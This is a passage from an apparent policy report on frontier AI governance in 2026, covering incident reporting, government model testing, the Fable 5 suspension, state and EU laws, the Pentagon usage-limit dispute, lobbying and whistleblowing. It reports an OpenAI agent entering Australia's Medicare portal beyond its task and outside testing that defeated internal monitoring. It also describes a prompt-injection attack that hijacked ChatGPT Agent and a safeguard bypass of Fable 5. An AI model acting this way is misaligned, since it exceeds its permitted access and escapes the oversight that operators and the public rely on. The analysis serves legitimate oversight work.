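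A company that finds the whole list too burdensome could start with four items: which worrying behaviours it monitors and how it would respond to them, how the abilities of its internal and public models differ, what safeguards it applies, and what share of changes to its training systems a human expert reviews. Charnock and colleagues want an update every 90 days, or sooner if internal use changes significantly.

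Outside scrutiny of this kind can find faults. A METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and discovered several new weaknesses. But the proposal covers only models that do privileged work inside the company, which leaves out the agent in the Medicare case. That agent entered the portal while answering practice questions during training and evaluation, and it had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products have. A company could follow the proposal fully and say nothing about models at that stage.

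Outsiders also can't easily check the reports. Charnock and colleagues think developers have little incentive to mislead, because regulators could later use a false statement against them. That deters a company only if someone might discover that the statement is false. In 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a joint assessment of risk, which makes some claims easier to test.

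Charnock and colleagues also acknowledge that pressure to publish may discourage a company from examining itself closely, because it would have to report what it found. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no case like OpenAI's there. Readers can judge that statement only if they know how the search worked and how often it misses an incident, so developers should report how thoroughly they searched along with what they found.

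### Incentives to publish and to stay silent

Companies have an incentive to publish research because it helps them recruit scientists, who build careers on their papers. Brundage's and Cunningham's departures suggest that restrictions on publishing can drive away people a company would rather keep. Companies have much less of this incentive to publish incident reports, which don't advance anyone's career.

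Disclosing unfavourable findings and incidents can earn a company credibility, because governments and large customers are more likely to believe a company that has admitted faults before. The company benefits most when the truth would probably come out anyway. If only the company knows about a problem, it loses nothing by staying silent unless someone reveals it.

Legal duties matter most in those cases. California, for instance, requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Kwon said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). A company that already reports its incidents has a commercial reason to support such a requirement, because without one it looks worse than rivals that don't report theirs.

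Competition discourages developers from publishing their methods, and fear of embarrassment and lawsuits discourages them from disclosing faults. When California's attorney general announced the lawsuit, he called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents" at OpenAI. The company complained that he was singling it out for a problem that every major laboratory had found. By October it was spending more than $500,000 a day searching its old records and had notified over 100 organisations. A developer that searched less would have spent less and found fewer incidents for a prosecutor to cite.

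## Government testing, reporting duties and orders about models

Officials in the United States and Britain can usually test a frontier model before its release only if the developer lets them. In 2026, however, the American government ordered Anthropic to restrict a model already on sale. Laws in California and the European Union have begun to require some of the reports that developers used to make voluntarily.

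### Testing before release

The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation do most of the government testing. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with the US centre in August 2024. Google, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026, by which time the centre had completed more than 40 assessments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

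NewsGhana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch* reports that developers often give the centre a version of a model with reduced safeguards or none. Testers can measure what the model would do for an attacker who got past the safeguards. Experts from other agencies may take part, and testing can continue after release. The two institutes published joint reports on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, but they don't have to publish their results. For many models, the public learns only what the developer includes in its system card.

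A developer can release a model the day after it receives a bad report, but the findings can still lead it to change the safeguards. In 2025 the American centre tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a web browser and other software for its user, and found two previously unknown security flaws. By combining them with hidden instructions to the agent, an attacker could take over the computer it was working on and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack succeeded about half the time, and OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to fix them, so the case doesn't show that government testers can get a company to accept a costly delay.

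President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, created a further route for testing. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark of cyber skills to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and officials can help choose those partners. The order rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence or approval. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that a previous draft had a 90-day window, and that an early version would have made the review mandatory. The review happens before the first outside users get a model, but possibly months after the company's own staff began using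 it.

Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026) suggests that taking part in the voluntary framework may be close to compulsory in practice, because a company that declines risks damage to its reputation and closer national security scrutiny. According to Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, the administration said on 3 August that it had finished the detailed framework but did not disclose the text, the measures testers would use or the starting date. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the text was still secret on 10 September. Hiding test questions is reasonable, because developers could train their models to answer them. Hiding the procedure is harder to justify, because outsiders then can't tell whether a company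 followed it.

The American centre's independence is also in doubt. Its previous director, Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, lost the job after four days, reportedly because White House officials worried about his ties to Anthropic. In November, staff at the centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, were reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Developers may hesitate to hand over an unprotected model if they think political officials will use the results against them. The public also has less reason to trust a favourable result.

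### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and the less restricted Mythos 5 to selected partners, the US government sent it an export control directive. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an order to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. US law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

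Officials cited national security in their letter but gave no details of the concern. They had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, an Anthropic shareholder, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Aydoğan Ağlarcı (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* that the company described the method as asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

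Anthropic complied but objected publicly. It said that applying the same standard to all frontier developers would in effect stop them from releasing new models. Engadget's *Anthropic blocks all customers' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes the company's view that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Anthropic said the directive did not meet those criteria.

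Over the next two weeks Anthropic worked with the government and Amazon on the reported weakness. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and said it blocked the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 became available to the public again the next day. MeriTalk reports that the decision came after Anthropic agreed to strengthen its safeguards and cooperate more closely with the government.

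In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards. It also promised to supply staff and computing power for government tests, and to quickly report significant new ways around its safeguards.

Anthropic says the danger was slight. In its tests, several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. If so, the technique added almost no risk, and the suspension took a useful tool away from people repairing software. But Anthropic ran these tests itself, and most of what the public knows about the episode comes from the company. Anthropic also reports that government testers examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. If so, the department's own experts thought well of the safeguards in place when the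 government acted.

Politics may have played a part, since Anthropic was already in a dispute with the administration over military use of its models. When Trump signed the June order, Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the administration could use such powers against companies it was in conflict with. But *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Officials' concerns about cyber capabilities were therefore not limited to Anthropic's models.

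This case passes the power, use and commercial tests more clearly than any other so far. The government had the power to restrict the model and used that power, and Anthropic would not have withdrawn a new product on its own. The tests do not show whether the decision was a good one. That was hard to judge partly because nobody had agreed how serious a way around a model's safeguards must be before a government should act. Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google for scoring such techniques. It would score each one on how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it needs and how easily others could find it.

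### State laws

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, how they use those assessments when deciding on release or extensive internal use, and how their internal governance ensures that staff carry out the procedures. The law doesn't require a safety committee or specify who must approve a release, and California cannot use it to block one.

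A company can also change its framework if it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days. The state can fine a company for breaking its published framework, so an ambitious promise carries a legal risk that a vague one doesn't. Anthropic, like OpenAI, has written a separate document for its legal duties and keeps its better-known safety policy as a voluntary commitment.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and developers must register with the state from November 2026. Amendments brought the act close to California's law, and the main remaining differences are a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and higher fines for repeated violations. Illinois has its own frontier law, SB 315. Congress could override some of these rules, and Pillsbury (2026) mentions a bipartisan draft that would temporarily displace certain state AI laws.

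| Law | Internal governance | Reports | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | A published framework that describes the company's governance and how it assesses risk | Critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; regular summaries of risks from internal use; a public report with each new model | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | A similar published framework | Critical incidents within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
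| EU AI Act | Assessment and reduction of systemic risks; under the code, clear responsibility at every level of the company | Serious incidents without undue delay; under the code, within 2 to 15 days depending on the harm | 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The American fines are tiny for companies of this size. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. A lawsuit by a state attorney general can still harm a company far more than the fine does, through bad publicity and lost trust. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which makes a developer's public claims somewhat more credible.

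The definition of an incident is a greater weakness than the size of the fines. Under SB 53, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get round controls can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agent injured nobody when it entered Australia's Medicare portal. Unless the agent's conduct met the deception test, California's 15-day reporting deadline would not have applied, even after the company knew what had happened.

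American agencies have since published a definition of an incident that fits such cases much better. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes ten practices that the National Institute of Standards and Technology and two security agencies issued on 16 October 2026. The agencies define an incident as any significant action that an agent takes without instruction and that breaks its operator's controls or policies, whether or not anyone gets hurt. They also advise companies to start or resume a training run only once leadership is satisfied with the risk assessment. The practices are voluntary, so the broader definition creates no duty to report.

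### The European Union's AI Act

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Developers of the most capable models must test them, reduce what the Act calls systemic risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. California and New York lack that last power. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a developer's annual worldwide revenue. For Anthropic, 3 per cent of revenue from the first nine months of 2026 alone would be about $1 billion.

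These powers mainly concern models on the European market, so if a developer withholds a model, the Commission may depend on the developer's goodwill for access. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. The Commission confirmed only on 1 June that it had reached an agreement to get access to the model, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026).

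A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply. Its safety chapter covers internal governance in more detail than the American laws do. A signatory must decide who oversees systemic risk, who manages it day to day and who checks that the procedures work, and give these people enough authority and resources. The signatory must also send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model's risks and safeguards. The company still chooses the people and decides whether to release the model.

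OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the whole code, though Google warned that parts of it could slow down AI in Europe. xAI signed only the safety chapter and objected to the copyright rules. Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. No Chinese developer was on the Commission's first list of signatories. Companies that did not sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they do.

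### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, the day after OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, Trump and six executives signed a one-page accord. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists the signatories: Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon founder Jeff Bezos attended but did not sign.

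The companies promised four layers of oversight:

- controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including whether it breaks into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and gets faults corrected
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives both sets of reports and ensures that the company deals with the problems

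Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. The signatories left open the possibility that governments would later make its measures law. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord has no common testing method and no government-appointed auditor. A company can therefore choose its own auditor, and two companies could pass audits that measured quite different things.

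The promised board committee has a duty to see that problems get fixed, but no stated power to halt a release. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can already halt releases, and Anthropic's board already had a small safety and risk committee. The promise could change more at Meta and xAI, though each company's founder could replace any director who sat on such a committee.

The companies began to act on the accord in November. OpenAI chose four outside organisations to assess its models from inside the company, and said their work would support its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials met all six companies on 3 December and agreed dates with them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire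 its auditor and announce how it will put the controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls and "will aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance. The White House announced no penalty for missing these dates.

### Governance and willingness to cooperate

Some evidence suggests that a public mission makes developers more willing to cooperate. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies with mission-based structures, signed agreements with the American centre about 20 months before Google, Microsoft and xAI did. But Google DeepMind had worked with the British institute since 2023, so it was hardly opposed to government testing. OpenAI and Anthropic were also younger companies that could use official tests to gain credibility with customers and governments.

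The timing of the later agreements is more consistent with legal pressure. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed one day after press reports that the administration was considering a compulsory review. Anthropic made its broadest promises to cooperate after the government had taken the company's best models off the market. Anthropic's share structure protects its founders from investors, but neither the founders nor the Long-Term Benefit Trust could lawfully have ignored an export order.

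Commercial differences explain American developers' responses to the EU code better than founder control does. Founders control both Meta and xAI, the main American developers that refused all or part of the code, but Google's founders also hold most of its votes, and Google signed. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft sell AI services to European businesses, which want to know that a supplier complies with the law. Meta earned its money from advertising and gave its models away, so it had less to gain from signing. Publishing weights also makes it harder for a company to promise continuing control over risks.

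Governance could still affect cooperation where the law leaves companies a choice. For example, OpenAI's committee could block M's release until the British institute had tested it, even if management wanted to release it quickly and no government was threatening to act. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published evidence that its board or trustees ever set such a condition.

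## Government contracts, usage limits and lobbying

A developer that sells a model to a government usually attaches a usage policy that rules out certain uses. In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop its limits, but Anthropic kept two of them. The lawsuits that followed made public an unusual amount of detail about how the company reached its decision.

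### The uses Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million and made similar ones with OpenAI, Google and xAI. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Anthropic's usage policy for the department was looser than its commercial one. For example, it allowed offensive cyber operations. It always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without a human decision.

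These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not read the department's prompts, and it could not alter a model or switch it off after delivery.

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's internal AI platform. The department wanted Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services, so accepting Anthropic's terms would have required an exception to his policy.

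Dario Amodei explained the refusal in emails to Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei thought Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He objected to surveillance because lawmakers had not written existing law with AI in mind. For example, American agencies can legally buy commercial records of people's movements and web browsing, and a clause allowing every lawful use would let them use a model to combine millions of these records into profiles of individuals.

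Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and called his concerns "understandable", but gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If Anthropic refused, the department would treat it as a danger to national security and designate it a supply-chain risk, which would exclude it from defence work. Hegseth might instead treat the company as indispensable and use the Defense Production Act, a law on essential supplies, to force it to provide Claude without the limits.

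Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred all military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. Read literally, the ban would have cut Anthropic off from Amazon and Google, which supply much of its computing power and also sell to the military. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received formal notice of the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing on contract language.

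### Who should set the limits

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) puts the government's case more moderately for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to a supplier that provides an essential system and keeps control over lawful military uses of it. He argues that neither voters nor Congress can replace Amodei, whereas voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law.

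The government also worried that commanders would have to stop in the middle of an operation to ask a company for permission. Michael said Anthropic's executives had suggested something close to this in December 2025, when they said the department could call them for an exception to one of the two limits. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy.

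Anthropic replied that the department makes military decisions and that the company had never objected to any particular operation. It was declining to sell its product for two uses. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department switch to another supplier.

The two sides therefore agreed on more than their public statements suggested. They still disagreed about whether a supplier may attach conditions to a sale. A condition restricts the state much less if officials can buy something similar elsewhere, and Hegseth himself said that he had many other vendors. His argument would be stronger if one developer were far ahead of the rest, because its refusal could then determine what the military could do.

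The argument that elected officials should decide how AI is used is also a better argument for legislation than for the "all lawful uses" clause the department wanted. Under that clause, executive branch officials decide what is lawful, often in secret. Congress could ban or permit particular uses for every supplier, and companies would then not need to set their own limits on them. Until Congress does, a company that sells without limits is also choosing which uses to support.

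### Two courts, two answers

The department had relied on two laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. In San Francisco, Lin ruled for the company on four of its five claims on 27 August, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond first. The law she applied concerns adversaries who might sabotage a system, and she saw no sign that Anthropic would do that. She added that the department could choose another supplier.

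The federal appeals court in Washington considered the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. It refused to suspend the designation in April and upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the definition of a risk depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges said they had no reason to doubt the company's noble intentions. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, who did not think the law covered "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

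The courts also interpreted some of the same events differently. *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Steptoe, reports that the appeals court majority relied partly on Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency. In what appears to be the same incident, Lin found that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had quickly helped to fix the problem. The appeals court asked only whether the department's fear was reasonable, and it deferred to officials on national security.

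Lin and the majority disagree less about the technology than it appears. Lin was right that Anthropic cannot access or change a model it has delivered, but the majority noted that the company builds restrictions into Claude before delivery, so a future version could refuse military tasks that an earlier one performed. The department and its cloud suppliers test each new version before using it and would probably notice a crude refusal, though they might miss a subtle one.

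On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal question of broad importance, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Two days later, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

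Anthropic therefore entered December 2026 with one ruling in its favour and one against. The department may remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in department work, but it may not enforce the wider boycott, and other federal agencies may buy Anthropic's products. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Michael said on television on 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, that the company was still "definitely" a risk. He said the department did not use Claude for "war activities". Yet according to news reports cited by Lin, the National Security Agency, part of the department, had begun using Anthropic's Mythos model in April.

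### The part played by Anthropic's board, trust and investors

Amodei negotiated with Michael for three months, met Hegseth with Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, and announced the refusal himself. He clearly had the power to refuse. No published evidence shows that the board voted on the decision, that anyone consulted the Long-Term Benefit Trust or that the other founders had to agree. Chris Liddell joined the board in February 2026, as the talks were failing. He and the trustee Richard Fontaine both had relevant experience, but what either advised is unknown.

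Reuters reported in early March that some Anthropic investors were pressing for an end to the confrontation and that Amodei had discussed it with Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive. Amazon had invested billions in Anthropic but had no voting rights, and Amodei kept both limits. Anthropic's structure probably made it easier for him to hold out, but a founder with majority control of an ordinary company could have done the same.

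The refusal does better on the commercial test than most of the decisions to delay a model. Three days before the deadline, Hegseth had told Amodei what the penalty would be, so Anthropic knew it was risking far more than one contract. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* notes that the company gave the court evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Anthropic also gained commercially, as Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store within days and the refusal strengthened a reputation that helps the company hire. But nobody could have counted on those gains to make up for a government-wide boycott.

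Four technology trade associations, whose members include some of Anthropic's rivals, also filed a brief in Washington supporting the company. They had an interest in the outcome because the department could use the same power against any contractor it disagreed with.

### The terms other developers accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work within hours of Anthropic's designation. The agreement allowed use for "all lawful purposes" but named three limits: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions.

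The wording of OpenAI's limits gave the department more freedom than Anthropic's two limits did, although OpenAI's look stricter. In the text OpenAI first published, the weapons limit applied only where law, regulation or department policy required human control. The department's directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" and does not ban autonomous weapons. OpenAI answered that the contract referred to the rules in force when it was signed, so the department couldn't avoid the limit by loosening those rules later. It also said that it would run the models in its own cloud with its own safeguards, which is more technical control than Anthropic had.

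Users and staff criticised the agreement, and within days Sam Altman admitted it had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". OpenAI and the department added that nobody would intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, and that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement. OpenAI repeated the three limits in a statement of principles in July. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes OpenAI's view that companies should "help inform those decisions, not make them alone".

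Criticism evidently improved the terms. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is not known to have played a part in either version. Amodei dismissed the first version as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff. Oddly, the department accepted built-in safeguards from OpenAI in the same week that it called Anthropic a danger for having some. Perhaps officials cared mainly about who would interpret the limits. The contrast also fits Lin's finding that they wanted to make an example of Anthropic.

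Google has moved furthest from its earlier position. In 2018 thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. It deleted both promises in February 2025. Demis Hassabis had reportedly obtained a ban on military use of DeepMind's technology when Google bought his company. He co-wrote Google's explanation for the change, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments that shared their values should work together.

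In April 2026 more than 600 Google employees asked Sundar Pichai to refuse classified military work. Google signed an agreement anyway, and The Information reported that it covered "any lawful government purpose". Google could revoke its 2018 pledge without anyone else's consent because the pledge was a statement of company policy. Staff had less influence in 2026 than in 2018, when the military could buy similar models from several other companies.

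xAI accepted all lawful uses for classified systems in February 2026. Its new owner, SpaceX, has much more government business to lose than Anthropic did.

| Developer | General rule for military use | Stated limits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Refused "all lawful uses" | No mass surveillance of Americans; no lethal autonomous warfare |
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes, with limits in the contract | No mass domestic surveillance; no directing of autonomous weapons; no high-stakes automated decisions |
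| Google | Any lawful government purpose, according to press reports | Reportedly says that the models are not intended for mass surveillance or for weapons without human oversight, but gives Google no veto |
| xAI | All lawful uses | None made public |

Amodei and Elon Musk were both protected from shareholder pressure, yet Amodei refused the clause and Musk accepted it. Their own views and their companies' dependence on military customers explain the difference better than their voting rights do.

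### Who decides what a company lobbies for

Developers also try to influence the laws that will bind them. A policy team usually drafts the company's position, and the chief executive or a senior deputy approves it. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, announced that the company backed federal testing of advanced models.

Directors can question a company's lobbying positions, but the formal powers of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and Anthropic's trust do not cover lobbying. Either company could therefore campaign against a safety law without consulting the people it appointed to protect its mission.

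OpenAI and Anthropic each reported spending about $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025, and Meta about $26 million. Much larger sums have gone into elections, mainly through super PACs, which are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts if they do not coordinate with a candidate's campaign.

| Group | AI developers or executives behind it | Known sums | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
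| Leading the Future | Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife, with the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz | About $125 million raised in 2025, including $25 million from the Brockmans | One light national framework in place of state laws |
| Public First Action | Anthropic | $20 million from the company in February 2026 | Candidates who support AI safety rules |
| Several committees for state elections | Meta | About $65 million, reported in February 2026 | Candidates friendly to the AI industry |

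Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. The Brockmans gave the committee roughly eight times what OpenAI spent on federal lobbying that year, and another $25 million to a committee supporting Trump. OpenAI treats Brockman's donations as personal, but he told Wired that his giving served OpenAI's mission. If so, OpenAI's president can promote his own reading of the mission without any director's approval, and with far more money than the company spends on federal lobbying.

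### Whether a safety mission predicts a company's position

The first major test was California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, be able to shut their models down and undergo annual outside audits. The state could have sued them over serious harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and OpenAI argued that Congress should regulate such risks. Anthropic asked legislators to weaken the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. After legislators made some of the changes Anthropic wanted, Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh" its costs but that he was not certain. Musk supported the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

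The following year Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a milder bill that became law. OpenAI did not endorse it and asked California to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead. The two companies also disagreed about federal pre-emption, where national law overrides state law. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to shield developers from state rules. When Congress considered a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, Amodei argued in The New York Times that it was too blunt. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

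A public mission did not predict these positions. OpenAI and Anthropic both had one and mostly disagreed, while Musk, whose company had just given up its benefit corporation status, supported the strictest bill. OpenAI also changed its position while its mission stayed the same. Altman proposed in 2023 that an agency should license powerful models, but in 2025 he told senators that requiring approval before release would be "disastrous". By October 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast, OpenAI was writing to Newsom in support of "effective shutdown controls" and annual independent audits, versions of which had been in SB 1047.

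Commercial interest explains the companies' positions somewhat better. Meta was publishing its models' weights and could not have shut down copies on other people's computers, so SB 1047 threatened its whole approach. Companies with users in every state save money if they face a single set of rules. OpenAI's October letter came three months after the Hugging Face attack, when it had strong reasons to look responsible. Anthropic already published most of what SB 53 required, so the law required little change from it and also bound its competitors.

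In October 2025, David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to obtain rules that would hurt start-ups. The text of SB 53 doesn't support that charge well, because its main duties fall on a few large developers, including Anthropic.

The commercial explanation is weakest for Anthropic's position on pre-emption. The company fought a policy the administration wanted, risking its relations with a government that was also a customer. Most of its rivals avoided that risk. In the leaked memo, Amodei told staff that the department disfavoured Anthropic partly because it supported AI regulation and had not supported Trump. That is his interpretation, and Lin based her ruling on the company's criticism over military use. But on 12 February 2026, during the dispute, Anthropic announced its $20 million gift to a group that opposed the White House on state AI laws. A company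 trying only to protect its government business would have put off that announcement.

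## Employees, outside assessors and courts as checks

When boards and trusts stay out of a decision, employees, outside assessors and courts may still restrain executives. Employees often learn of a problem first, but they can lose their jobs and shares if they speak up. Outside assessors see only what the company agrees to show them. Courts can make a company hand over documents and change its conduct, but usually long after the decision.

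### What leaving OpenAI used to cost

Until May 2024, people who left OpenAI had 60 days to sign an exit agreement or risk losing their vested equity, the stake they had already earned, which was probably worth millions of dollars. Those who signed could not criticise the company for the rest of their lives, or even say that the agreement existed. Kelsey Piper, the journalist who revealed the terms, described them in a passage that Willison reproduces.

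Daniel Kokotajlo said he gave up his equity in OpenAI so that he could speak freely, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. He was one of eight people known for their safety concerns who had recently left the company. Another, Jan Leike, had led a team working on the control of future, more capable models. OpenAI had promised the team 20 per cent of its computing power, but Leike said the team had struggled to get enough.

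After Piper's report, OpenAI told former staff that it would not enforce the ban on criticism and would never cancel vested equity. A spokesperson said in a statement carried by NBC Los Angeles that the company was "incredibly sorry that we're only changing this language now". OpenAI could still put pressure on critics, because staff could sell their equity only in sales that it organised. When senators asked it to give up any power to exclude critics from those sales, it repeated its promise not to cancel equity.

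In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower law protects people who report illegal conduct, whereas much of what worried them was legal. They asked companies to:

- stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism
- let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert body
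- support open criticism, as long as it protects trade secrets
- not punish staff who go public after other channels have failed

Companies have the most reason to resist the last request. An employee and an executive will often disagree about whether internal channels have failed, and the company cannot take back a secret once it is public.

### Protection for whistleblowers

OpenAI's whistleblowing policy, the *Raising Concerns Policy*, published in October 2024, forbids retaliation, provides an anonymous telephone line and confirms that employees may go to government agencies. It covers AI safety concerns as well as misconduct. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out two weaknesses. Reports go through the company's legal team, which would also defend the company in any dispute over the complaint. Most staff also work under contracts that the company can end at any time,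 so a general promise of protection may not reassure them. Anthropic was preparing to publish its own policy in December 2025.

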